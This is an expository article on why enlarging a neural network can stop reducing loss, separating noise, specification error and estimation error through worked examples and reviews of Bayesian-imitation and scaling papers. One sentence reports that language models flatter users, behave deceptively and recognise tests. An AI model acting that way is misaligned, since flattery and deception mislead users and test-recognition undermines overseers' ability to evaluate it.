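# Why a larger network can stop improving a learned model: estimation error and specification error

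## The parts of a predictor's error and what a fixed specification means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error. People use such networks to forecast the weather, predict the next word of a text and estimate physical quantities from measurements. A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, and designers usually raise it by adding parameters, either by making layers wider or by adding more of them. More capacity generally improves predictions, but the gains tend to shrink until adding more barely reduces the loss.

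Sometimes a larger network stops improving the model because the outcome is partly random and no predictor could do better. The plateau can also come from too few examples or from training that stopped too early. A less obvious cause is the assumptions people make before training begins. A network can almost perfectly match the best predictor those assumptions allow, but if the assumptions are wrong, the resulting error remains however large the network is.

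### A bus, a bell curve and a network

Suppose a bus is due at eight o'clock and its route crosses a railway line. On half of all mornings the crossing is open and the bus comes on time, give or take a minute. On the other half, a train closes the crossing and the bus comes ten minutes late, give or take a minute. Traffic, trains and passengers together make up the process that generates the data, which is called the true distribution and written P*.

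Before training a network to forecast the arrival, the designer chooses which facts it receives, such as the date, the weather or the train timetable, and whether it outputs a single time, a bell curve or something more elaborate. The designer also chooses which loss training minimises and whether the design favours some patterns over others from the start. Together, these choices make up the specification. Suppose the designer supplies only the date and asks for one bell curve. A fixed specification means that these choices stay the same while the network grows from a thousand parameters to a billion.

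The target predictor, T, is the predictor a perfect network would give under the specification. For the bus, T is the best single bell curve, which is wide enough to cover both clusters of arrivals and peaks at five past eight, when the bus almost never comes. The trained network, Q, is what the designer has after fitting a few hundred mornings, and its curve might peak at six minutes past eight. More capacity can bring Q closer to T but cannot change T.

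A Bayesian specification lists a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the weight each hypothesis has before any data arrive. Each new observation shifts the weights towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. T is then the posterior predictive, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, with each prediction weighted by the probability of its hypothesis given the data so far.

### Three terms that add up to the loss

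The usual score for a probabilistic forecast is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a continuous outcome a probability density takes the place of the probability. The expected log loss of the trained network splits exactly into three parts:

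E[−ln Q] = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ T) + E[ln(T/Q)]

All the averages are over outcomes that P* generates and, where there are inputs, over the inputs too. The proof is to write −ln Q as −ln P* + ln(P*/T) + ln(T/Q), where P* and T cancel, and then average each term.

H(P*) is the entropy of the true distribution. It is the noise floor, the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows P*. The specification error is KL(P* ‖ T), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with T when P* generates the data. It does not depend on Q. The remaining term, the average of ln(T/Q), is the estimation error, which is the trained network's extra loss relative to its target.

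The idea extends beyond log loss to any strictly proper loss, meaning any loss for which only the truthful forecast has the best average score. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) restates the general rule that the expected loss is an entropy-like term for the true distribution plus a divergence between truth and forecast. Log loss is convenient because its divergences chain together neatly when T is the intermediate term.

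Entropy is a fixed property of P*, and a KL divergence is never negative. The estimation error can be negative, depending on the choice of T. If T is the best predictor that the specification permits, and Q obeys the same specification, then Q cannot beat T on average, so the estimation error is zero or more. If T is a Bayesian predictor, this is guaranteed only when its prior is right. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from sources whose parameters were drawn afresh each time. When the test sources came from the same prior as the training sources, the network's excess loss over the Bayesian predictor equalled a KL divergence between the two forecasts, so it could not be negative. When they fixed some of the source's parameters by hand, this was no longer guaranteed.

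A network that copies T imperfectly can have a lower expected loss than T. Suppose the specification puts a uniform prior on a coin's bias, so T gives heads a probability of 0.5 before the first toss. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, T's expected loss on that toss is 0.69 nats. A badly trained network that happens to output 0.6 has an expected loss of only 0.59 nats, so its estimation error is −0.10 nats.

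Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found this on a larger scale. Their transformers read up to 16 noisy examples of a linear relation and predicted the next value. In training, every relation came from a fixed list; in the test, new relations came from a continuous Gaussian distribution. The Bayesian target for the training list has the wrong prior for that test. With up to about 64 relations on the list, the networks matched this target and failed on new relations just as it does. With longer lists they beat it on new relations. (The experiment measured squared error, for which the subtraction works the same way.)

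Making the network larger did not always help. When the list of relations was long enough, further training on the same list moved a network away from the wrong target and towards the predictor with the right prior. The length needed was between 2,048 and 4,096 relations for a small transformer and between 16,384 and 32,768 for a larger one, and making the small network deeper or wider increased it. For lists between those two thresholds, more training therefore moved the larger network, but not the small one, towards the wrong target.

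### One bell curve for two peaks

The bus has a tidier relative that allows exact arithmetic. Let the outcome be +1 or −1 with equal chance, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcomes pile up in two narrow peaks. The specification lets the network output one Gaussian, which means one mean m and one variance v. Since the outcome has mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, the expected log loss of any such forecast is

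½ ln(2πv) + (1.01 + m²) / (2v)

The best mean is 0. With m = 0, the expression is smallest at v = 1.01, where it equals ½ ln(2πe × 1.01), or about 1.42 nats, which is the loss of T. The noise floor is about −0.19 nats, the sum of the entropy of one narrow peak (about −0.88) and the uncertainty about which peak it will be (ln 2, or about 0.69). It can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The specification error is the difference between the loss of T and the noise floor, 1.61 nats. Since e^1.61 is about 5, the true distribution typically assigns about five times as much density as T does to the actual outcome.

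Suppose that a trained network outputs a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.5. Its loss is 1.46 nats, so its estimation error is about 0.04. A wider network or longer training might remove that 0.04. The specification error of 1.61 nats is the same at every width, because the hidden layers only produce m and v, and T already has the best possible m and v. Adding three output numbers, for a total of two means, two variances and a mixing weight, gives a two-component output that can match the true distribution exactly and eliminate the 1.61 nats.

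*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) covers the general case. A network that minimises squared error learns the conditional average of the outcome, and the remaining error gives a single overall variance. This kind of training cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and variance. In Bishop's example of a robot arm, two different settings of the joints can put the hand in the same place, but the average of those settings need not be correct. His remedy was to let the network output the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. With enough components in the mixture and enough hidden units in the network, this can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired. Classification into a fixed list of classes does not have this problem, because the conditional averages are the class probabilities, which fully describe the distribution.

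The specification error also depends on the choice of loss. When the two-peak forecast is scored by squared error, a constant prediction of 0 has an error of 1.01, which no forecaster could improve on. The specification error is then zero, even though the predicted value practically never occurs.

### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

Ruling out every shape but one is an extreme case of inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner prefer some explanations of the same data to others. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) notes that Tom Mitchell, who defined inductive bias in 1980, also proved that a learning algorithm without it cannot outperform memorisation. Since every learner needs some bias, the useful question is how a wrong bias affects the learner.

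Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule out some solutions, from soft inductive biases, which allow every solution but favour some. His standard example of restriction is a convolutional network, a common design for images, which applies the same small filter at every position and so treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The soft version starts with an unrestricted network and adds a penalty that grows as the parameters depart from the convolutional arrangement. In a simpler example, fitting a low-order polynomial is a restriction, while fitting a high-order polynomial and penalising the coefficients of higher-order terms more heavily is a soft bias.

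In Bayesian terms, a hard restriction that excludes the true distribution gives it a prior weight of zero. Updating multiplies weights, so no amount of data can raise that weight above zero. A soft preference instead gives the true distribution a small positive weight w. The weighted average over all hypotheses then assigns the data at least w times the probability that the true distribution does, so its total log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by at most ln(1/w), however many outcomes there are. For w = 1/1000, this limit is about 6.9 nats. In the two-peak example, each outcome favours the true shape by 1.61 nats on average, so about five outcomes are enough to cancel prior odds of a thousand to one against it. The hard restriction to one Gaussian adds an average of 1.61 nats of loss per outcome, or roughly 16,000 nats after ten thousand outcomes.

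In one experiment by Feder and Urbanke, neither more data nor a larger network removed the error caused by a hard restriction. Each token in their training sequences stood for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols followed independent random chains. The Bayesian predictor for this family gives no weight to sources outside it. For the test they scrambled the token labels, which made the chains dependent. In theory, however long the sequence, the Bayesian predictor's loss would remain 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor with the source's true parameters. After 1,024 tokens, this excess was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for a two-layer transformer. The transformer's estimation error was thus about 0.01 bits, and nearly all of the rest was permanent. Four-layer networks came closer to the Bayesian predictor earlier in the sequence, cutting the gap after 32 tokens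 from 0.209 to 0.062 bits, but the Bayesian predictor's own excess loss was still more than two bits. This case also shows that a specification can come from the training data, since nothing in a transformer's design requires independent chains.

Wilson goes further and calls restriction biases unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His evidence includes three small regression problems, on which a penalised fifteenth-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a second-order and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one at every data set size. He also cites work in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well as a built-in constraint when tested on molecules, which have the symmetry exactly, and much better on data that had it only approximately. The argument for restrictions is that they save data. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023), a study of predictions that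 change the behaviour they predict, argues that a wrong but simple model can beat a method with no model, because the error from finite samples vanishes quickly and the permanent error may be small. The two positions are compatible. A well-made preference can save much of the data that a restriction would, but somebody has to know which preference to build in, and this was fairly clear in Wilson's examples.

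### Four reasons for a plateau

A wrong specification is one reason a loss curve flattens as a network grows. The curve then levels out above the noise floor, at the loss of T.

Limited data is another. Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, gave the classical account for radial basis function networks, which add up Gaussian bumps. Two things separate a fitted network from the regression function, the true average outcome for each input. The best network of the given size may still fall short of that function, and training on finite data may fail to find the best network. For n bumps, l training examples and k input dimensions, they proved that with probability greater than 1 − δ the squared distance is at most of the order of

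1/n + √[(nk ln(nl) − ln δ) / l]

As the network grows, the 1/n term shrinks, but the square-root term grows because the same examples have to determine more parameters. With the data fixed, the bound therefore falls to a minimum and then rises. This trade-off is closely related to the one statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms balance when n is about the cube root of l/k, so a thousand times more data justifies a network only ten times larger.

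But it is an upper bound, and real networks can do much better. The review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, covers later results that hold for networks of any width because they limit the size of the weights instead of their number. So more parameters may increase the error from finite data, but they do not have to. The theorem also assumes that the regression function belongs to a class that such networks can approximate as closely as one likes, which means it assumes the specification error is zero.

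Optimisation can produce a plateau by itself. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added an error term for training that stops short of the best fit to the examples. They distinguished problems limited by data from problems limited by computing time. When computing time is the limit, each training step of a larger network takes more computation, so the same time allows fewer steps or a less exact fit. Enlarging the network may then bring no gain, even though the larger network could do better with more time. Stopping early can also be useful. Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, note that the training algorithm's contribution to the error is typically negative, since early stopping and similar techniques raise the training loss but lower the loss on new data.

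The last reason is that the network has reached the noise floor, so there is nothing left to learn. Where that floor lies depends on what information P* is conditioned on. Suppose an instrument reveals the sign in advance in the two-peak example. The entropy drops by 0.69 nats, from −0.19 to −0.88, and a single Gaussian becomes a perfect description because the network can now put it on the correct peak. For the bus, the train timetable might do the same. Leaving the sign out of the inputs is a specification error if P* is conditioned on the sign; otherwise, the same 0.69 nats count as noise. An analyst therefore has to fix the list of available information before calling any loss irreducible. The asymptote of a fitted loss curve cannot distinguish noise from specification error because it includes both.

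### The same errors under other names

Papers use these terms in conflicting ways. In classical learning theory, including the work of Niyogi and Girosi and of Bottou and Bousquet, "approximation error" is the shortfall of the best function in the class, and "estimation error" is only the effect of finite data. The class is usually the set of networks of a given size, so adding parameters enlarges it and reduces the approximation error. In the three-term identity, a shortage of parameters instead counts towards the estimation error, as do a shortage of examples and imperfect training, because all three separate Q from T.

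| Cause of the extra loss | Name in the three-term identity | Classical learning theory | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes vary even for a forecaster who knows P* | Noise floor | Bayes risk | Bayes error, aleatoric uncertainty |
| The assumptions are wrong, at any network size | Specification error | Approximation error of a class that leaves out the truth | Misspecification error, inductive-bias error |
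| Too few parameters | Estimation error | Approximation error | Misspecification error |
| Too few training examples | Estimation error | Estimation error | Statistical error, generalisation error |
| Training stops short of the best fit | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Algorithm term |

"Misspecification error" is the term most likely to mislead, because it appears in two rows with opposite implications for larger networks. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* uses it for an error that remains however many samples are collected, because the assumed family of distributions excludes the true one. *Operator Learning* (2025), a review of methods that learn maps between functions, describes the same situation but calls the result approximation error. In Jeon and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a network of unlimited width generates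 the data and a network of limited width learns from them. Their misspecification error comes from the learning network's limited width. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), the bound on misspecification error falls in inverse proportion to the width and does not depend on the amount of data. A reader who mistook this error for specification error would conclude that a larger network can correct a wrong specification.

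The term "Bayes risk" can also mislead when the network imitates a statistical model. Rödder and colleagues train networks on simulated data to reproduce a Bayesian estimator, and their Bayes risk is that estimator's loss in the simulated world. Changing the network's architecture changes neither this risk nor T. If the simulator misdescribes the real world, T's loss on real data includes a specification error that their Bayes risk leaves out.

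## Theory: networks trained to imitate a stated Bayesian model

A Bayesian model's hypotheses and their prior weights may fit on a page, while a single prediction requires a sum over more possibilities than any computer can go through. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu proposed using large neural networks for this computation. If they are right, there is at least one task on which networks can keep improving as they get larger.

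### A page of rules and a very large network

Bengio and Hu divide reasoning into knowledge and inference. The knowledge belongs in a world model, which describes how things work and explains the observations with as few assumptions as possible. Because observations are limited, a world model with too many adjustable parts will overfit, meaning it will fit accidents of those particular observations. Inference uses the knowledge to answer questions. Even a few pieces of knowledge combine in an enormous number of ways, so exact inference soon becomes impossible. A larger network approximates it better.

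Their example is the board game Go. A page of computer code can state the rules, but playing like a champion takes a very large network, because nobody can work through all the possible continuations. The rules also let a computer generate new training data by playing as many games as needed. Because there is no fixed set of examples to memorise, the network can grow without overfitting. The computationally intensive search takes place during training, so the finished network can answer quickly. This is called amortised inference.

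In the three-part split of the loss, generated examples reduce the estimation error. Go is a favorable case for this method because the rules used to generate the games are exactly right, so the specification error is zero. If a programmer forgot the ko rule, which stops players from repeating a position forever, every generated game would follow the faulty rules, and a larger network would become better at the faulty version of Go.

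Outside games, people have to learn the world model from real observations, so the method uses two sets of data. The real observations determine the posterior and therefore T, while the generated examples only train Q to imitate T. More computing can produce more generated examples if there are too few. But too few real observations leave the posterior spread over wrong hypotheses, which increases KL(P* ‖ T), and generating more examples cannot reduce that error. The same distinction applies when scientists train networks on simulations.

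Bengio and Hu expected less from the language models of the time, which used one network both to store knowledge and to draw inferences. They wrote that further scaling was unlikely to fix factual errors and unpredictable behaviour, and that robust human-level reasoning would need additional inductive biases. Part of their evidence was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. A larger network can do worse on such a task because it has learned its target better. A next-word predictor is trained to match the text people would write, so where people often write something false, a closer match is wrong more often.

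The forecast about reasoning now looks too pessimistic. By late 2026 language models were solving research-level problems in mathematics without a separate world model. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, credit larger networks, more data, more computing and human feedback with turning language models into increasingly general problem solvers. The forecast about reliability has held up better. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, still list flattery of users, deceptive behaviour and the ability to recognise tests among the documented problems. But as developers enlarged their networks in those years, they also trained models by trial and error and let them reason at length before answering, so neither outcome shows the effect of size alone.

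### The promise that a larger network always helps

The Scientist AI research programme, led by Bengio, builds on the same separation. Its aim is a predictor that has no goals of its own and only estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior over theories that describe causes and effects in the world. The prior favours short theories by halving a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down.

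In 2025 the designers of Scientist AI argued that a larger network would always do better and that they could use the largest one their computing resources allowed. Their training loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the posterior, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. The world model generates the training examples, so only computing power limits the supply, whereas a network that imitates human answers eventually runs out of them.

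This argument concerns only the distance between Q and T. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states that the posterior itself can be wrong because of misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior, so its safety guarantees hold relative to the posterior, not the true distribution. All three problems increase KL(P* ‖ T), and more real observations can fix any of them unless the theories or the prior exclude the truth.

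They likewise define an accurate predictor as one that approaches the posterior, allows for the intended meaning of each question and is cautious. A predictor fails the test of caution when it is clearly more confident than the posterior, for example when it gives a statement a probability above 95% and the posterior gives it less than 90%. A network that gives a falsehood 99% passes this test if the posterior also gives it 99%.

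Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one theory in their class is correct. They defend this by allowing theories of any length, in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, since people can express every known scientific model in one of these. They also assume that, as training continues, the network converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask. They do not prove this assumption, which is very close to the claim that more computing always helps. Convergence in the limit also does not guarantee improvement at every step, and they note that the error rate need not fall steadily while data and computing are finite.

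### Theories that training misses or misjudges

The 2025 plan already described two ways in which training could go wrong, and a larger network does not straightforwardly cure either.

The network has to propose theories itself, because it starts with no sample of good ones to copy. A formula then scores each theory by multiplying its prior weight by the probability the theory gave to the data. The designers compared this to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A walker would know the height of every spot visited and could guess where other peaks might lie, but could be sure only after visiting every spot. The mountains stand for groups of similar, highly probable theories, which statisticians call modes. If training never reaches a mode, the network may give it almost no weight.

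Missing a mode is an estimation error, since the exact posterior includes the missing theories. But adding parameters does not by itself make the search explore new theories, and to an outside observer the result resembles a hard restriction. New observations may strongly favour a missing theory but have no effect if the system never considers it. The designers suggested giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate. This would keep it from overlooking known theories, though it could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

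The second difficulty is that the network may also have to estimate how probable each theory is. Updating a theory's weight requires its likelihood, the probability that it assigned to the data. A theory may specify how often rain wets the grass, but finding the overall probability of wet grass also requires summing over snow, sprinklers and every other unobserved cause. The designers expected the network to approximate these sums as well. When a theory requires a lot of computation, a limited network tends to underestimate its likelihood and therefore gives it too little weight. Their example was quantum physics, whose equations apply to molecules in principle but soon become too hard to solve. A limited network would therefore give more weight to chemical theories, which are less general but require much less computation.

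A hypothetical example shows how estimation error and specification error can interact. Suppose theory A is right and gives the data an average log-likelihood of −1.0 nats per observation, while a cruder theory B gives −1.2. Exact updating favours A by 0.2 nats per observation, or a factor of e^20 (nearly 500 million) after a hundred observations. Suppose also that a small network underestimates A's log-likelihood by 0.3 nats per observation. Updating with its estimates favours B by 0.1 nats per observation, and more data strengthens the mistake. With a larger network that cuts the underestimate to 0.1 nats, updating favours A again.

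The small network's failure is by definition an estimation error, because T, computed exactly, favors A. It looks just like a specification error, though, because the system settles on the wrong theory and further observations do not help. As the network grows, the loss could stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop once the underestimate falls below 0.2 nats, so such a plateau would be weak evidence of a specification error.

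### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is wrong

So far we have assumed that at least one hypothesis in the class is true. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966) that when none is true, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution as observations accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates. The review *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes such results as Bayesian counterparts of earlier work by Huber and White on maximum likelihood, the method that picks the single best-fitting hypothesis.

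The reason is that updating multiplies weights. For two hypotheses A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes with each outcome, and in the long run the average change in A's favour is

KL(P* ‖ B) − KL(P* ‖ A)

If A is closer to the truth, B's relative weight shrinks exponentially, even when A is wrong too. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves a similar result for agents who choose actions and learn from the consequences. In that result, each hypothesis's divergence from the truth is averaged over the actions, weighted by how often the agent has taken each one. Which wrong hypothesis gains the most weight can therefore depend on the situations the data cover.

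For example, suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, but the model has only two hypotheses, 50% and 90%. Their divergences from the truth are 0.193 and 0.044 nats per toss. After a hundred tosses, the odds in favour of 90% have typically grown by a factor of nearly three million. T is then almost certain of 90%, but this certainty is justified only as a comparison between two wrong hypotheses. T keeps losing 0.044 nats per toss on average, however many more tosses it sees.

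More data can even make T worse. If the prior gives a weight of one quarter to 50% and three quarters to 90%, T's first forecast is 80%, which is correct. The tosses then move T's forecast towards 90%, and a network that imitated T perfectly would make the same error. The designers of Scientist AI valued Bayesian averaging because it avoids relying entirely on one theory when several fit the data. Here that benefit shrinks as data accumulate, because the weight ends up on a single hypothesis.

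### What more data can repair

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, bound how much a wrong prior increases the loss before the limit is reached. They assume that the learner updates exactly, and compare it with a forecaster who knows the true parameters.

Their theorem uses a stand-in for the true parameters, meaning a random quantity that carries information about them but can only take values to which the wrong prior gives weight. For any such stand-in, the learner's average excess loss per outcome, over n outcomes, is at most the sum of three terms:

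- the loss from predicting with the stand-in instead of the true parameters
- the KL divergence between the stand-in's distribution and the wrong prior, divided by n
- the cost of learning the stand-in from the data, which vanishes as n grows

With unlimited data, only the loss from using a stand-in remains. This loss is zero if the wrong prior gives weight to the same parameter values as the right one, because the true parameters can then serve as their own stand-in. This is the earlier distinction between soft preferences and hard restrictions, and here the bound holds for any amount of data.

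Jeon and Van Roy work out examples in linear regression, where the outcome is a weighted sum of d features plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Each weight has a variance of 1/d under the true prior. If the learner's prior centres the weights on the wrong values, the bound on the extra loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the prior fixes one weight at zero, in effect leaving out a feature, a loss of 1/(2dσ²) nats per outcome remains. With ten features and a noise variance of 0.001, that is 50 nats. The loss is so large because the learner's forecasts are very confident, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

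The learner can do much better by assuming more noise. If it sets the noise variance to σ² + 1/d, so that the effect of the missing feature counts as noise, the permanent loss falls to ½ ln(1 + 1/(dσ²)), or about 2.3 nats in the same example. This assumption is also false, since the real noise variance is only σ², but it removes most of the loss caused by omitting the feature. A network that imitates the first learner would approach an excess loss of 50 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for one that imitates the second, and making the network larger would not change either limit.

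### A nearly perfect copy of the target

Li and Teng study which Bayesian guarantees remain when a network only approximates the target T, as real networks do, and they combine both errors in one formula. They assume T is a weighted mixture of possible sources that includes the true source P* with prior weight w. The network's shortfall, KL(T ‖ Q), is at most η bits. This divergence covers the whole sequence of outcomes and is averaged over sequences that T generates, as in training.

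For squared error, Li and Teng prove that the part of the shortfall caused by too few generated sequences shrinks exponentially as their number grows. This supports Bengio and Hu's argument that generated data can remove one source of error and leave the network as the bottleneck. Under log loss, however, a network that gives zero probability to an outcome it never saw in training has infinite loss when that outcome occurs. For some sets of allowed predictors, this makes the expected loss infinite for any finite number of training sequences.

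After training, the network faces sequences from P* alone. Its total excess loss on them, however long they run, obeys

KL(P* ‖ Q) ≤ e/(e − 1) × [log₂(1/w) + η/w]

For the proof, suppose we sample from T by drawing a source and then a sequence from that source, and we mark the sequence if the source was P*. A fraction w of the sequences are then marked, and the marked ones follow P*. Given only a sequence x, the probability that it is marked is wP*(x)/T(x). We then mark each sequence x that the network generates with the same probability. Let r be the fraction of the network's sequences that are marked, and Q₁ the distribution of the marked ones.

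Because the marking rule is the same for both, it adds nothing to the divergence between T and Q. The chain rule for KL divergence splits that divergence into a part for the marks, a part for the marked sequences and a part for the unmarked ones. The last part is never negative, so dropping it gives

η ≥ d(w ‖ r) + w × KL(P* ‖ Q₁)

where d(w ‖ r) is the divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities w and r. Dividing by w shows that KL(P* ‖ Q₁) is at most (η − d(w ‖ r))/w. This is where the term η/w comes from. The network's shortfall is an average over all sources, in which P* has only a share w, and in the worst case the entire shortfall falls on P*.

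The last step is to replace Q₁ with Q. No sequence is more than 1/r times as probable under Q₁ as under Q, so this adds at most log₂(1/r) bits. If the network underweights the true source, r is below w, which makes this term larger but also increases d(w ‖ r), using up part of η. Li and Teng show by calculus that log₂(1/r) is at most e/(e − 1) times the sum of log₂(1/w) and d(w ‖ r)/w. Adding the bounds gives the theorem.

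Suppose the true source has a prior weight w of 1/1024. Then log₂(1/w) is 10 bits, and e/(e − 1) is about 1.58. A network with a shortfall η of 0.01 bits has η/w = 10.24, so its total excess loss is at most about 1.58 × (10 + 10.24), or 32 bits. Improving the network until it matches T exactly lowers this bound only by about half, to 15.8 bits, and the remainder is due to the true source's prior weight.

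For the perfect network, the usual limit on the extra loss from a soft preference is tighter. This limit is the base-2 logarithm of 1/w, where w is the source's initial weight, so a weight of 1/1024 gives 10 bits. The network loses exactly 10 bits if the data eventually identify the source, because the source's weight then rises from 1/1024 to 1, which is ten doublings.

### Rare sources and good averages

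Li and Teng describe how to build a network whose average shortfall from T is at most 0.01 bits on sequences from T, but which loses ten more bits than T on the true source. Suppose the true source always produces the same string of zeros and ones, and no other hypothesis can produce its opening digits. T gives that opening a probability of 1/1024. The network copies T everywhere except after this opening, where it predicts the next ten digits as if they were fair coin tosses. This loses ten bits on about one in a thousand sequences from T, or 0.0098 bits on average, but it loses ten bits every time on the true source. T also loses ten bits while it identifies the source, so the network loses 20 bits in total, not far below the limit of 32.

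The same construction works for Solomonoff's universal prior, the most inclusive prior in the theory. It covers every source that a computer program can simulate and gives each one a weight of roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. Li and Teng prove that, for infinitely many sources, some network with shortfall η has a total squared error of the order of η × 2^K, so the possible error doubles with each extra bit of K.

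This complicates the defence of Scientist AI's main assumption. Its designers admit theories of any length, which makes it likely that the truth is somewhere in the class, and they give longer theories less prior weight instead of excluding them. The exact posterior can overcome a low prior weight with a loss of about K bits. For an approximate network, the theorem gives a comparable guarantee only if η is no larger than about K × 2^−K. For a theory that takes 100 bits to state, that is a shortfall of about 10^−28 bits, too small for any training run to reach or even measure. Broadening the class lowers the prior weight of any complicated truth, so the network has to be more exact.

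Even for less extreme priors, the bound soon becomes uninformative. A shortfall of 0.01 bits per token over a thousand tokens makes η equal to 10 bits. With w = 1/1024, the bound is then about 16,000 bits, or 16 per token, which is the loss from guessing uniformly among about 70,000 tokens. But the faulty network in the proof is constructed to fail exactly where failure adds least to the training loss. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training produces such networks.

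Li and Teng also prove that if sources come up as often as their prior weights imply, the average excess loss of Q equals that of T plus KL(T ‖ Q). The network's imperfection therefore adds at most η on average, or 0.01 bits in the example, which is much less than in the worst case. The two results are consistent because ten excess bits on a source with a weight of 1/1024 add only about 0.01 bits to the average. Those ten bits would barely change the score on a benchmark that averages over many tasks. Li and Teng think this partly explains why language models can have excellent average scores and still do badly on rare tasks.

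That reassurance depends on the prior matching the mix of tasks that the network will meet. Li and Teng therefore consider a change of mix in which no source becomes more than C times as common as in training. The network's average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor with the right prior for the new mix is then at most e/(e − 1) × (log₂ C + Cη). If a family of tasks makes up 1% of the training mix and a user needs only those tasks, C is 100, and with η = 0.01 the limit is about 12.1 bits. A perfect network, with η = 0, would lower it to 10.5 bits. Raising the family's share of the training mix to 10% would lower it to 5.4 bits even with the imperfect network, provided that η stays the same. The actual losses may be smaller than these upper limits, but in this example changing the prior lowers the limit more than enlarging the network could.

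## Theory: the error of very wide networks

A network can have a prior even if nobody trains it to imitate a Bayesian model. Under the usual rules for setting starting weights, widening the layers gradually turns the network into a regression method with a fixed Gaussian prior, and theorists can calculate the squared error that remains at infinite width.

### Bias, variance and the 1992 argument

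Let g(x) be the regression function, the true average outcome for input x, and let f(x) be the prediction of a network trained on one data set. Imagine drawing many data sets of the same size and training a network on each, and let m(x) be the average of their predictions. Since f − g = (f − m) + (m − g),

(f − g)² = (f − m)² + (m − g)² + 2(f − m)(m − g)

Now average over the data sets. The factor m − g is the same for all of them, and f − m averages to zero by the definition of m, so the last term vanishes:

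E[(f − g)²] = (m − g)² + E[(f − m)²]

The term (m − g)² is the squared bias, and the other term is the variance. If g is 10 and two equally likely data sets lead to predictions of 7 and 9, then m is 8, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. The total error is the sum of these two terms and the noise floor.

Bias differs from specification error. The average m is taken over networks of one size trained with one procedure, so a network that is too small, or that stops training early, can be biased even when the specification is correct.

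Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, measured bias and variance on artificial data. They trained networks on 100 independent data sets, each containing 100 points labelled by whether they lay above or below a sine curve. A network with 15 hidden units, the nodes between input and output, did best. They then blurred the boundary by moving each point a random distance before choosing its label. With the blurred boundary, a single hidden unit did best, because the variance of the larger networks outweighed their lower bias. With five hidden units, the variance was about 0.13 and the squared bias about 0.05.

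Geman and his co-authors concluded that a general-purpose network would need far too many examples to learn a hard task such as recognising objects in real scenes. They argued that designers would have to build in the important properties, and that finding the right ones was a harder and more fundamental problem than learning. Their best evidence came from handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit according to the most similar training examples, did about as well as a neural network when similarity was the number of matching pixels. When they measured similarity by how much one digit had to be distorted to match another, the same method made significantly fewer errors with the same examples.

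Their forecast about learning was wrong. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learn a wide range of tasks to a superhuman level. Later measurements also contradict the idea that variance must keep rising with network size. But the argument about representation holds up well when the number of examples is fixed, and the theory of wide networks makes it exact.

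### When the two errors do not simply add

Bias and variance add because the average over data sets removes the cross term. No such average is available when a single trained network Q is compared with the target predictor T. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, take T to be the best function in a misspecified class and write the squared error, averaged over test inputs, as

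E[(Q − g)²] = E[(T − g)²] + E[(Q − T)²] + 2E[(T − g)(Q − T)]

Suppose that at some input g is 10 and T is 8. A network that predicts 9 and a network that predicts 7 are equally far from T, but their squared errors are 1 and 9. The cross term is −4 for the first network, because its deviation from T offsets part of the mistake in T, and +4 for the second, because its deviation adds to that mistake.

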